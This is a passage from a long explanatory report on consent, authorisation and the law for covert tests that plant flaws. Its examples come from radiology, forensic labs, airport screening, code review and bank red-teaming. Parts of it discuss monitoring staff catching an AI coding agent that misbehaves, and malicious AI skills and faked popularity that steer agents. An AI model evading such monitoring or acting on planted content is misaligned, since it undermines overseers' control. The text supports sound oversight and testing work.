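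In both cases, nobody from the affected community saw the plan. A kernel developer could have told Minnesota's board that patches go to people, and a moderator could have told Zurich's committee that the forum banned AI-written comments. The Zurich committee's promise to coordinate with communities is therefore probably its most useful reform. Coordination need not ruin a covert test, because a board can consult a small control team instead of the whole community.

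## Can people consent to a test and still be surprised by it?

Standing consent lets people agree to a test and still be surprised by it. In a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, fourteen hospital radiologists gave written consent, and researchers then slipped 100 old mammograms into their ordinary screening work over nine months. No radiologist reported recognising one.

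Testers can choose among at least six arrangements, which run here from the most open to the least.

| Arrangement | What it measures | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| A replica whose participants know that it contains planted flaws | What people can find when they are looking | How hard they look on an ordinary day |
| A replica whose participants agree to be misled, or to hear the purpose later, and get a debriefing | Judgement without a specific warning | Real stakes, real workload and the rarity of real flaws |
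| Standing consent to planted items in live work | Everyday performance by people who know that tests exist | The behaviour of people who have never heard of the tests, or who decline |
| Consent by a representative | Everyday performance without individual warning | Each person's own choice |
| Consent afterwards, with a right to withdraw data | Everyday performance by those who leave their data in | The choice to take part, and perhaps the most embarrassing results |
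| No consent | Everyday performance by everyone the test reaches | Any choice, and often the chance to ask people what they were thinking |

The table may suggest that a test becomes more realistic as people consent to less. That is only partly true.

### How much does a warning change?

A warning just before a test can greatly change the results. In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues asked 150 people, most of them experienced developers, to review code containing two planted vulnerabilities. All of them had agreed to take part in a study about improving code review, but the researchers mentioned their interest in security problems to only some of them. Those who heard about security were eight times more likely to find the vulnerabilities. Adding a checklist made no significant difference, even when the researchers tailored it to the planted vulnerabilities.

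But a warning doesn't help everyone. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) had 146 developers review code without mentioning security in the invitation, then told them that the code contained a vulnerability. Many who had missed it found it on a second look, but 60 (41%) never did. Developers who can't find a flaw after being told it is there would hardly do better without being told. A tester who only wants to show that reviewers miss a certain kind of flaw can therefore sometimes announce the test, and a failure is then stronger evidence of the weakness than it would be in a secret test.

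In a study of 17 radiologists, RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) reports that 41% noticed AI-generated X-rays when they believed they were judging image quality, and that their mean accuracy was 75% once they knew some of the images were AI-generated. The difference between these figures is not the size of the effect, because the first is a share of radiologists and the second is a share of images. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), the 41% is seven of the 17 radiologists. Half of the images behind the 75% were real, so guessing would have scored about 50%.

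All these warnings came minutes before the task or during it, so they are weak evidence about standing consent, in which people are notified months before a test.

### Planted cancers in a working clinic

Evans and colleagues used 50 mammograms with visible cancers and 50 normal ones. They gave the cases fictitious names and kept the results out of the official records. A radiologist who tried to file a final abnormal report then learned that the case was planted. Each radiologist saw only about seven planted cases in nine months.

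Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory, in about three hours. They missed an average of 12% of the cancers, whereas the group had missed 30% of the same cancers in the clinic. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed.

Evans and colleagues think the radiologists did better in the laboratory mainly because cancer was more common there. Half the laboratory cases showed cancer, compared with about 1% in the clinic even after the researchers had added cancer cases, and people are more likely to miss things they seldom find. The researchers doubt that the radiologists tried harder in the laboratory because they knew they were in a study, since no patient there seemed to depend on them. The design can't rule this out, because both the frequency of cancer and the radiologists' awareness of being tested differed between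 the two settings. A laboratory test with cancer as rare as in the clinic would have required the radiologists to read thousands of normal mammograms.

Code review has the same difficulty. Reviewers at Tarn, the invented software company, might see one malicious change among thousands of honest ones. No volunteer will read that many for an experiment, but reviewers already do in their live work. This is a good reason to test during live work, but not to test without consent, since the radiologists had consented and still missed 30%.

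### Mock evidence in Houston

Accredited forensic laboratories have to test their analysts, who usually know which samples are tests. In 2015 the Houston Forensic Science Center, which examines evidence mainly for the city's police, also began mixing mock cases into real work. It announced publicly that analysts in five sections would not know whether they were working on a real case or a test (Houston Forensic Science Center, 2016).

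*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) explains how the laboratory's staff create a mock case. For drink-driving, they buy blood with a known alcohol level, remove the vendor's label, and put the tubes in a standard police kit. They invent a driver, obtain a case number from the police records system and take the kit to the police property room. Many other kinds of evidence need a request from an officer, so several officers have let the laboratory use their names. The laboratory tells them about each test so that they don't reveal it if an analyst calls.

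The people who prepare the cases belong to a separate quality division that reports to senior management, so they work much like a control team. To protect bystanders, they use fingerprints from staff volunteers under false names and invent only property and other non-violent crimes, because examiners search for prints from those crimes only in a local database.

By the end of 2018 analysts had completed 901 of these tests, all satisfactorily, and had recognised 51 as tests. Forty of the 901 were second examinations that the examiners knew were checks, so a fairer recognition rate is 51 of 861, or about 6%. The rate was 3% in toxicology and 11% for seized drugs. Analysts recognised some tests because the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer's, and the quality staff now write more messily or use their non-dominant hand. One firearms examiner correctly identified a test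 because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it before.

An analyst who spots a test gets a Starbucks gift card, and one who mistakes a real case for a test pays a dollar. This encourages people to report their suspicions, though some may still keep quiet, so the 6% figure is probably a minimum. Hundl and colleagues say that the reward made analysts hyperaware of the programme. That would be a problem for a researcher studying how analysts work when nobody tests them, but it matters much less to the laboratory, because the programme is permanent. Analysts who take more care because any case might be a test also take more care with real evidence.

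The programme has found few mistakes in analysis, but it has found one in case handling, where a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box requesting fingerprint work. The laboratory then added a third check. A replica that gave analysts only the sample would not have revealed that mistake.

*Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* supports the programme as a way to learn how often forensic methods give wrong answers, which courts need to know. *Blind testing in firearms* reports the programme's results from 51 mock cases up to June 2021. Examiners declared no false matches or false exclusions, but they called 40% of comparisons inconclusive. The laboratory had made the cases difficult on purpose, to find the limits of the method, so the 40% may not apply to ordinary casework. Tarn would also have to choose between planting difficult flaws,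 to find out what its reviewers can't catch, and planting typical ones, to estimate how many they miss.

### False weapons at the airport

Many airports test their baggage screeners during ordinary shifts. Software merges a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb with the image of a real passenger's bag, and the screener gets feedback on whether they found it. The system is called threat image projection, and many countries require it. It measures screeners' performance and gives them practice at finding things that almost never turn up.

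Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger found in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the false threats, in line with earlier figures of 80% to 90%. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports whose results fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

The false threats don't always look real. The researchers asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images, and estimated that 34% of images contained a visible defect or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. These figures probably overstate what screeners notice on a shift, because the raters had just spent an hour learning what defects to look for. When the researchers asked only whether an image looked artificial, the figure was 14%.

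It is possible to put a limit on how far this inflates the hit rate. Suppose that screeners caught every one of the unrealistic 34%. To reach 88% overall, they must then have caught about 82% of the realistic ones:

(0.88 − 0.34) ÷ 0.66 ≈ 0.82

The more serious danger is that screeners learn to look for defects in the picture instead of weapons in the bag. A bomb in a test image might float above a laptop at an angle that would be impossible for a real one. Riz à Porta and colleagues raise this as a possible security problem and cite an earlier study in which screeners recognised some of the images because they looked artificial. Code reviewers could easily learn to look for signs of a test instead of faults in the code if every planted change came from a new account on a Monday.

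Analysts and screeners have not consented as freely as the radiologists did, because testing comes with the job and someone who objects may have to find another one. "Fair notice" describes their situation more accurately than "consent". Fair notice may be enough for an employer checking its own staff, provided the penalties are reasonable. Houston's gift card is easier to defend than a suspension based on a badly drawn gun. An outside researcher needs agreement from people who can refuse. Volunteers can refuse more easily than employees, and an open-source project could ask its maintainers once a year whether they are willing. The notice that Sakana AI's reviewers received was close to this.

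### What replicas can show

Some experiments would be indefensible in live work, such as giving radiologists false advice about real patients to see whether they follow it. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, ran such an experiment with old chest X-rays and six radiologists who had agreed to take part.

The radiologists believed they were helping to evaluate several AI programs, but the programs didn't exist. One of the researchers had chosen the "AI" results and made 12 of the 90 wrong on purpose, including four that called a cancer normal. Radiologists missed those four cancers 2.7% of the time without advice and 21% to 33% of the time with the wrong advice, depending on how the researchers presented it. The researchers left out the results of one radiologist who partly saw through the cover story, and they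 explained the deception afterwards. All six radiologists are among the paper's authors, so presumably they didn't strongly object to having been deceived.

With five radiologists and four cancers, each percentage is based on only 20 readings, but other experiments had similar results. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with simulated AI advice. When the advice was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports that false AI findings also swayed inexperienced readers most, and did not sway very experienced ones.

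We can fairly safely conclude from this that wrong advice misleads people, especially beginners, but the percentages don't transfer to a hospital. Dratsch's simulated AI was wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, and a hospital would probably stop using a product that bad. Bernstein and colleagues also point out that their radiologists faced no legal or financial consequences for a mistake. Even pretend consequences had some effect, since radiologists raised slightly more false alarms on the AI's advice when they believed its results would stay on file.

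Code reviewers seem to lean on AI in a similar way. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted flaws in small programs and had 29 developers review them, sometimes alone, sometimes with a review by ChatGPT, and sometimes with a complete list of the planted flaws. The researchers had written this list but passed it off as automatically generated. Developers who got a review concentrated on the places it mentioned. Those with the ChatGPT review found no more of the serious flaws than those working alone.

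Tarn's managers could therefore learn much from volunteers about whether people still check code that the AI reviewer has not commented on, but not how often people at Tarn do so. The programs in the experiment were at most 528 lines long, and none of the developers had forty other requests waiting. The developers were also keener than most, since the researchers had invited 82 and could use the work of 29.

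Replicas can also help explain a failure. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time (2026)*, researchers labelled human-written code as the output of an invented AI tool, CodeForgeAI, and tracked reviewers' eyes as they read. Eye tracking can show whether a reviewer who approved a flaw ever looked at the line, while a live test might show only the approval. That helps in deciding whether to train reviewers or give them less to read.

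### The download experiment

In *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, Lucas Shen and Gaurav Sood (2026) report two experiments on whether fake popularity makes developers install a package, the weakness that the two ClawHub demonstrations had relied on. They ran both in 2023 without asking the people affected. In the first, they randomly picked 100 of 622 new Python packages with public GitHub pages and had acquaintances give them stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. For 25 of these, they also bought 50 stars each. In the second, a script downloaded each of 4,814 packages 100 times, which added about 480,000 fake downloads to the official counts. Neither experiment had a detectable effect on how many other people downloaded the packages.

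The researchers planted no malicious code, collected no personal data and kept the numbers small. They argued that "full prior consent would destroy ecological validity", meaning the match between an experiment and real conditions. They also acknowledged that the package maintainers had not agreed to take part, and that finding no effect did not remove this objection.

Their argument works for the developers choosing packages. Anyone who knew that some of the stars were fake would have paid less attention to stars, and the researchers had no practical way to contact everybody who might look at a package. The argument works much less well for the maintainers. The main outcome was downloads by other people, so a maintainer who had agreed that her package might get artificial stars that year would not have distorted that measurement unless she told those people. Volunteers' packages might differ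 from others, but the researchers could still have made a fair comparison by assigning the stars at random among the volunteers. They would have lost some secondary measurements, such as how often maintainers published new versions.

The extra stars may also have affected the maintainers. Within about a week, 37 of the 522 packages without extra stars had lost their public page, compared with three of the 100 that got them. Shen and Sood suggest that the stars may have encouraged the owners, in which case some people kept a project going partly because of insincere praise.

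The lack of consent also made the experiment less informative, because it led the researchers to keep the boost modest. They could not rule out that a boost on the scale attackers use would work. Silverfort, for example, had pushed its skill to the top of its category, a much larger boost than 50 stars. The researchers could have shown fake numbers of any size to volunteers choosing between simulated packages. Shen and Sood propose such a study for future work, along with a register of maintainers who agree in advance to experiments. They also suggest testing the AI agents that now choose packages for developers, which would not require deceiving a person.

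### Asking a representative, or asking afterwards

If even a general notice would spoil the result, a representative might agree on the reviewers' behalf. The representative should share the reviewers' interests, so an elected maintainer or a staff council would be suitable, but not the manager who wants the figures. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne et al., 2025) compares experiments like the Linux study with medical trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers. In those trials, researchers should involve the public more when the risks are greater.

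A representative can tell a tester that twenty plants are too many, or that June is a bad month because of a release, and can insist that no names reach management. But a representative can't know which reviewers would have refused. An organisation could partly solve this by letting people join a permanent opt-out list for experiments. The tester could then send the plants to other reviewers without revealing that a test was coming.

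Asking for consent afterwards is easier, and people may well give it. The kernel developers who had answered the Minnesota patches agreed within two days to the release of their emails. But by then a reviewer has already spent time on the fake patch and can only decide what happens to the data.

Withdrawals can also distort the result. Suppose that 60 reviewers each get one planted flaw and 12 of them, or 20%, miss it. If six of those 12 are embarrassed and withdraw, the researcher is left with six misses among 54 reviewers, or 11%. The researcher could at least warn readers by reporting how many people withdrew. Sen and colleagues note that debriefing may be impractical in large or anonymous online studies. Without it, many of those affected would never get the chance to withdraw.

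### How many plants does it take?

A single planted flaw that nobody notices proves that the checks can fail, but it is very little evidence of how often they do, because a reviewer who misses one flaw in ten and a reviewer who misses nine in ten could both miss the first one. Catching a single flaw is equally weak evidence. None of Minnesota's three flawed patches got in, which is compatible with any true acceptance rate up to about 63%.

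Suppose that Tarn plants 60 flaws and its reviewers miss 12. The best estimate of the miss rate is 20%, and the uncertainty around it depends mostly on the number of plants. A common way to calculate it is the Wilson method, which RSNA names for some of the intervals in the X-ray study. With *p* for the observed rate, *n* for the number of plants and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

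(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 12 misses in 60, this gives (0.232 ± 0.106) ÷ 1.064, so Tarn's reviewers might miss roughly 12% to 32% of flaws.

A narrower interval requires many more plants, and each plant adds to the risk of an escape. The last column uses the hypothetical 1% risk per plant from the earlier example.

| Plants | Missed | 95% interval for the miss rate | Chance of at least one escape |
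|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 | 7% to 45% | 14% |
| 60 | 12 | 12% to 32% | 45% |
| 240 | 48 | 15% to 26% | 91% |

Even these intervals are too narrow if a few reviewers handle all the plants. Suppose six people review ten each, and one of them is careless. Tarn then learns about the same reviewer from each of that person's misses. If a tenth of the variation in misses comes from differences between reviewers, the 60 plants provide only as much information as about 32 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 10% to 37%.

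Tarn should also count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects everything never misses a flaw. Evans and colleagues planted 50 normal mammograms for this reason. Radiologists wrongly flagged 20% of them in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, though that difference could be due to chance.

### Which questions need live work?

A test needs to use live work when the answer depends on the ordinary workload, the rarity of real flaws, or how work passes from one person to another. For example, a test might measure how often a flaw gets through Tarn's review in a normal month, or how long the night engineer takes to notice data leaving a clinic. Most such tests can use standing consent.

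A replica is enough to find out whether reviewers can recognise a certain flaw, why they miss it, or whether wrong AI advice misleads them. It is also better for comparing two ways of working. To tell reliably whether a new checklist has cut the miss rate from 20% to 10%, Tarn would need about 200 plants with the checklist and 200 without. Running that many live would be reckless, but in a replica the main cost would be money.

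Medical researchers who want to infect volunteers must show that no other method would work, and Sen and colleagues list documenting failed attempts at alternatives among the requirements. A tester who wants to proceed without consent could reasonably be held to the same standard. Testing without consent is hardest to replace when studying how people behave where no testing programme exists, because announcing one would change their behaviour. Even then, a researcher could get a representative's agreement, or ask for consent to "studies of how we work" months before planting anything.

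## How do organisations authorise covert tests of themselves?

An organisation can permit a covert test without its staff knowing, because the people who give permission are not the people the test deceives. NIST's definition of covert testing requires upper management to have full knowledge of the test as well as to permit it. A chief executive who tells the security team to try whatever it likes has given permission without knowing what the test will involve.

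The European Union has a detailed procedure for authorising covert tests in finance. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires the most important banks, insurers, payment firms and exchanges to have testers attack their live systems at least every three years, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide*. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. They closely follow TIBER-EU, a voluntary scheme that the European Central Bank (ECB) and national authorities already used and that the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) describes. Only DORA and its technical standards are legally binding, and they take precedence over the scheme, as an ECB supervisory guide (2025) explains.

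The attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks, and the regulation says it should be covert so that the conditions are realistic.

### Finding out who can say yes

Someone must find out who can authorise a covert test before anyone plans it. In 2019 Iowa's state court administration hired a security company, Coalfire Labs, to test its buildings. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020), the contract allowed the testers to impersonate staff, follow employees through doors and enter restricted areas, but not to subvert alarms or force doors open.

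Early on 11 September, two testers, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, entered the Dallas County courthouse and set off an alarm. They waited for the police, as their procedure required, and showed the deputies a letter of authorisation listing state officials and their phone numbers. The deputies called some of the officials and seemed satisfied. Then the county sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived, and the two men spent almost 24 hours in jail on charges that included felony burglary. Prosecutors later reduced the charges to trespass and dropped them in January 2020. The men sued for wrongful arrest and defamation, and the county paid them $600,000 more than six years after the arrest (Slashdot, *County Pays $600,000 To Pentesters It Arrested For Assessing Courthouse Security*).

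Leonard insisted that he controlled the courthouse and that only he could authorise such work, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026). Coalfire's chief executive, Tom McAndrew, told KrebsOnSecurity that his company hadn't understood that the state owned some things and the county owned others. The settlement compensated the testers without resolving who could have authorised the test.

The planning had other faults too:

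- The testers found a door unlocked, let it lock, and then opened it with a plastic cutting board. Leonard took this to be forcing a door. He also said they had tried to turn off the alarm, which Coalfire denied.
- One official named in the letter didn't answer the phone. Another said he did not believe the men had permission for a physical break-in.
- Court officials said afterwards that they had not expected tests outside business hours.
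- The client had asked Coalfire not to tell the local police, and state officials didn't tell them either.

The last of these was probably the most dangerous, because it sent deputies to what looked like a real burglary in the early morning. A test of the courthouse's locks and alarms would still have worked if one senior police officer had been told in advance. The warning would have spoiled a test of the deputies' response, but the court administration had no authority over the deputies and so no right to test them.

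Chris Nickerson, who founded another testing company, thought people should hold Coalfire accountable for poor planning and contracts instead of celebrating it. His criticism is fair, because a client may commission a break-in once in ten years, whereas a testing company does it for a living and is better placed to ask who owns the building. McAndrew said Coalfire would probably insist on informing the police before testing public bodies. He also questioned whether a security chief's word was enough without a lawyer's review.

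### Writing the rules of engagement

In the European procedure, the testers write a plan before they attack anything. It sets out the targets, the schedule, the methods they may and may not use, the measures for controlling risk, and how everyone will communicate. It must also state the ethical limits on social engineering (tricking people). *Planning for Information Security Testing*, from ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security professionals, suggests that the rules of engagement should also record whether the test is covert.

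According to NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, all parties agree to the rules before penetration testing starts (quoted in Pivot Point Security, 2018). The catalogue also makes red-team exercises subject to rules of engagement. In a covert test, the staff under test can't be among the parties who agree, so somebody else has to consider their interests when the rules are written.

The European regulation forbids testers to destroy equipment without authorisation, deliberately interrupt critical functions, attack systems outside the agreed scope, or disclose the results without permission. These prohibitions mainly protect the bank. The ECB's framework advises banks to write contracts that also forbid blackmail and threatening or bribing employees. Under the framework, the plan should also explain how the testers will protect people's privacy. An organisation that cares about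 its staff should copy the longer list. It might also ban false messages about pay, health or family, because an employee may remember a fake redundancy notice long after the company has fixed the weakness it exposed.

The rules should also include examples. Coalfire and the sheriff evidently understood "forcing a door" differently, and a sentence about latches would have helped more than the general term.

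The bank's board and a public authority, often a central bank or financial supervisor, approve the scope of the test. The control team and the authority then approve the plan of attack. The testers can change the targets or the timetable later only with approval from the control team's lead and from the test managers, the officials who follow the test for the authority.

### Appointing a control team

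Under the regulation, only the control team, the board, the authority, the testers, and a firm that researches likely attackers for them may know about the test. Everyone else who defends the bank, including its suppliers' staff, is not told.

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) recommends keeping the control team as small as possible. The team needs a lead with a mandate from the board, a few people who know the systems well, and one top executive the lead can take difficult decisions to. It also needs a way to find out when staff have noticed something. It must work independently of both the testers and the staff under test.

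The ECB's weekly estimates add up to roughly 400 to 950 hours for the lead on a single test lasting about 14 months, and roughly 250 to 530 hours for each of the other members. A software company testing its code review would need far less time, but it should still choose people who have time to respond when they are needed.

A control team can also reduce the deception in a test. The European rules let it give testers a "leg-up", such as a login or information about a system, if the testers run out of time or options. An organisation not bound by those rules could give one from the start. If it wants to know whether monitoring staff notice an intruder, it can give the tester an account, so that nobody has to trick an employee into revealing a password. The testers record the help they received so that nobody mistakes the result for proof that a stranger could have got in without it. An outsider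 testing without permission can't get this help and may have to deceive several people to reach the one check they want to study.

### Stopping the test and recognising a real attack

Under the regulation, the control team's lead may suspend the test without the authority's approval if it threatens to damage data or assets or to disrupt critical functions at the bank, its suppliers or elsewhere in the financial sector. This is sensible, because the lead may have only minutes to act. As a last resort, the lead can instead continue the test with the staff's knowledge, but only with the authority's approval.

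Staff can also do damage by responding properly to an attack they believe is real. The regulation requires the control team to assess this as a separate risk. The ECB's examples are staff shutting down critical servers, reporting the incident to a supervisor or calling the police. In such cases, the lead should pause the test and deal with the problem, revealing as little as possible. Otherwise the control team should not interfere, since the test is partly meant to find out how staff respond.

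To distinguish the test from a real attack, the control team has to know exactly what the testers have done. Under the ECB's framework, testers log all their actions and report to the control team at least once a week, and the ECB strongly recommends daily meetings. But an alarm can't wait for the next meeting, so the control team's lead needs to be able to reach the testers immediately and ask whether they caused it. If they can't confirm that they did, the control team should treat the attack as real.

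A real intruder may well turn up during a test lasting three months or more, and the ECB lists discovering one as a reason to suspend the test. A control team's worst mistake would be to assume that a real attack was part of the test and call off the response. The team is more likely than the staff to make this mistake, because only the team knows a test is under way.

### Cleaning up, debriefing and fixing

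When the attack ends, the testers must remove any hidden means of access they installed, delete the passwords they obtained and shut down the channels they used to control their software. The regulation also calls for kill switches tied to the test's scope and dates. It requires a procedure for backups, because restoring one made during the test could reinstall the testers' software.

The ECB prefers to leave much of the clean-up until the testers and staff have reviewed the attack together. This preserves the evidence but leaves the testers' tools in place for longer. It would be a poor rule for a planted software flaw, which the control team should remove immediately and study in a copy.

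The control team's lead must tell the defending staff about the test after the attack phase. The testers then have four weeks to write their report. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the staff write their own report on what they detected and what they think of the testers' findings, and both sides must replay the attack step by step. This gives the people who were deceived a formal chance to dispute the testers' account, which the Linux maintainers did not have after the Minnesota study.

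The bank must then write a plan for fixing each weakness, giving the root cause, the remedy, the expected completion date, the staff responsible, and the risks of doing nothing. The plan is due within eight weeks of the authority confirming that the two reports are complete. This requirement makes the deception easier to justify, because deceiving people for three months wastes their effort if nothing changes as a result.

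### An AI developer testing its own staff

The European rules cover financial firms, not AI developers, although an AI company that supplies a bank could become part of that bank's test. AI developers do a lot of red-teaming, but it offers little guidance on testing staff. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues) examined six well-known exercises, all of which tested AI models rather than the employees who oversee them, and found no standard for disclosing the results. In 2026 METR, an independent evaluation group, carried out authorised exercises inside AI companies, under terms covering what its researchers could access and publish.

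Suppose Tarn, the invented software company, wants to know whether its monitoring staff would notice one of its AI coding agents doing something it shouldn't. Tarn could borrow most of the banks' procedure, but no public authority would be following the test. Tarn would need a substitute for that authority, such as a board member or an outside reviewer with no stake in how the monitoring team performs.

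| Decision | Who decides at a European bank | Who could decide at Tarn |
|---|---|---|
| What to test | The board and the authority | The chief executive, after a lawyer has checked who owns each system |
| Who joins the control team | The lead, with the authority's validation | A lead from outside the teams under test, with the independent reviewer's agreement |
| How to attack | The control team and the authority | The control team and the independent reviewer |
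| Whether to suspend the test | The control team's lead | Any member of the control team |
| How to continue after staff detect the test | The control team proposes, and the authority validates | The control team proposes, and the independent reviewer agrees |
| Whether the test followed the rules | The authority | The independent reviewer |

The head of monitoring should not authorise a test of the monitoring team, because she may want a good result and she decides her staff's pay. The chief technology officer, who is above both her and the testers, could brief her afterwards with everyone else. But if the test might lead her to shut down a live system, someone close to her in the chain of command must be on the control team and ready to intervene.

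To keep planted items out of training data and releases, the control team should list every item before the test starts, with its fingerprint, its location and the account that submitted it. An automated check can then compare each training dataset and release with this list and block any matches. The check should also track the pull request and the account, because reviewers often ask for changes, and altering a single character gives a file a new fingerprint.

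The item can also leave traces in reviewers' comments, agents' logs and records of past incidents, which Tarn may use to train its models. A comment approving a planted flaw could teach the next model that the flaw is good code, and a record of a staged incident could enter the data as a real one, so the list needs to include these records too. The simplest precaution is to hold back all data from the stages under test until the control team has accounted for every item. Copies and backups made during the test need the same check, for the same reason that banks need a procedure for theirs.

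The block must not reveal the test. If an engineer sees a message saying that the control team has stopped a release, everybody will soon know about the test. Tarn could send these alerts only to the control team, and one member of that team would need the authority to delay a release for an ordinary reason. If an item still gets into a training run, the control team should stop both the run and the test.

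**Using the results against employees.** The ECB's statement that its tests do not end in a pass or a fail refers to the bank, not to its employees. The Commission's regulation contains no rule against disciplining an employee whom the testers fooled, so a company has to decide this itself before the test. Tarn should promise that a missed plant will not affect anyone's pay, promotion or job. A reviewer who expects punishment has good reason to reject anything unfamiliar or to hide mistakes.

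A promise about how managers will use the results matters more than a promise of anonymity. In a small team, everyone knows who was on duty during the test, and the people involved have to take part in the replay for anyone to learn much from it. The control team can still report figures for the whole team and keep names out of the written record.

If a monitor misses nearly everything, managers can still assess that person openly, with warning and enough cases to support a conclusion, and offer training first. Deliberate misconduct is an exception. If the test happens to reveal that a monitor has been selling access to customer records, Tarn can investigate as it would after any other discovery. It should write this exception down in advance and keep it narrow, or managers will be tempted to call carelessness misconduct.

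Tarn could also tell new staff that it runs unannounced tests, which gives them at least fair notice and perhaps a chance to give standing consent. It should not copy the banks' timetable, under which an employee deceived in the first week of a 12-week attack hears nothing for almost three months. Code review produces results quickly, so Tarn could test in two-week rounds and debrief people after each one. In later rounds, Tarn would be testing reviewers who knew about the earlier ones, but a company that wants better reviews probably won't mind.

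### What an owner can't authorise

An organisation can authorise tests of its own systems and, within the limits of employment and privacy law, its own staff. The ECB says that a bank's consent removes many of the legal concerns about a test. But a bank can't waive its customers' privacy by signing a contract with a tester, and the ECB's framework lists collecting data about employees and customers, including from the dark web, among the activities that need legal analysis.

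Suppliers have to give their own consent. Article 26 of DORA, reproduced in Springlex's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT*, requires a bank to do what is needed to ensure that suppliers within the scope of the test participate. The ECB suggests speaking confidentially to the supplier's senior management early on and including a few of its staff in the control team. It also advises banks to put a right to test into their contracts with suppliers. Tarn would need similar agreements with the company that hosts its servers and any contractor that checks its training data. Without them, it would repeat Coalfire's mistake of testing a building without the owner's agreement.

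Authorisation is harder when the reviewers are volunteers. Tarn owns the open-source component it publishes, so it can authorise a test of the checks on that component. But some of the reviewers may be strangers who help in their spare time. They have no employment contract in which Tarn could have given them notice, and they are not paid for the evening they spend on a fake patch. Tarn's authorisation would protect the tester from a complaint by Tarn, but the volunteers could still reasonably object that nobody had asked them. Bug bounties and legal safe harbours, which invite outsiders to look for flaws, have the same limit, because a company can offer access only to what it controls.

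Tarn also can't consent for the clinics that use its software, let alone for their patients. If a simulated data theft could leave a clinic without its patient list for a morning, Tarn needs either the clinic's agreement or a test that can't affect the clinic.

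## What does the law allow an outsider to do without permission?

Unlike the Iowa testers, an outsider who plants an inert exploit has no letter of authorisation to show the police. How much that matters depends mostly on what the exploit does once somebody accepts it. Emailing a flawed patch to a public list is probably not a computer crime in the United States, but it could lead to one if the patch later runs on the project's servers and sends information back to the tester.

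### Unauthorised access

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law on computer crime, forbids people to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access they have. It has no exemption for research. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which concerned a police officer who took money to look up a licence plate using his valid login. The Court held that he hadn't broken the Act because he was entitled to use the database, even though he wasn't supposed to use it for that purpose.

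*Van Buren* helps a tester who only submits things. Anyone may email the Linux developers, open a pull request on a public project or upload a skill to ClawHub, and a bad purpose probably doesn't make that unauthorised access. The ruling helps the Amazon Q hacker much less, if the hacker did obtain credentials that Amazon had never issued to them.

The law is less clear when planted code runs on somebody else's computer. People who installed Silverfort's skill chose to run it, but they thought it was an email and calendar tool, and a court might decide that they hadn't agreed to the hidden part. The CFAA also has a separate offence of sending code to a computer and intentionally damaging it. Disabling the exploit is a good defence to that charge but a poor one to a charge of unauthorised access, which doesn't require damage.

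Owners can sue under the Act too, but they have to show a loss. Some courts have taken a remark in *Van Buren* to mean that only technological harm counts. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which a court refused to count what the social media company X spent on lawyers and investigating how a research group got its data. Other courts have been more generous to owners. The disagreement matters for covert tests because a harmless plant mostly takes up people's time.

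### Fraud without a break-in

Xiao and colleagues became interested in fraud law while planning a study of online age checks. They had taken care not to access any system without authorisation, but they still needed to give the systems false information. When they discussed the plan with a legal clinic, they found that anti-fraud laws were a bigger obstacle than laws against unauthorised access.

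The broadest of these is the federal wire fraud law. A prosecutor has to prove a deception that mattered, an intent to defraud, the use of interstate communications, and a scheme that would have cost the victim money or property if it had worked. The law doesn't require a break-in, and an email may satisfy the communications requirement.

Whether a planted exploit counts as wire fraud will usually depend on whether property was involved. The Supreme Court has limited wire fraud to traditional property interests, so misleading a reviewer is not enough, and wasting the reviewer's time probably isn't either. But the Court has treated confidential business information as property, in a case about a journalist who leaked forthcoming articles to investors. A tester who tricks a company into revealing its source code or how its private checks work might therefore have obtained property, even without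 profiting from it.

Testers can point to *Desnick v. ABC*, in which an appeals court rejected a fraud claim over undercover reporting. The court reasoned that a scheme to expose bad practices is not fraudulent. That reasoning fits some tests better than others, because a tired reviewer who misses a well-hidden flaw has not really engaged in a bad practice.

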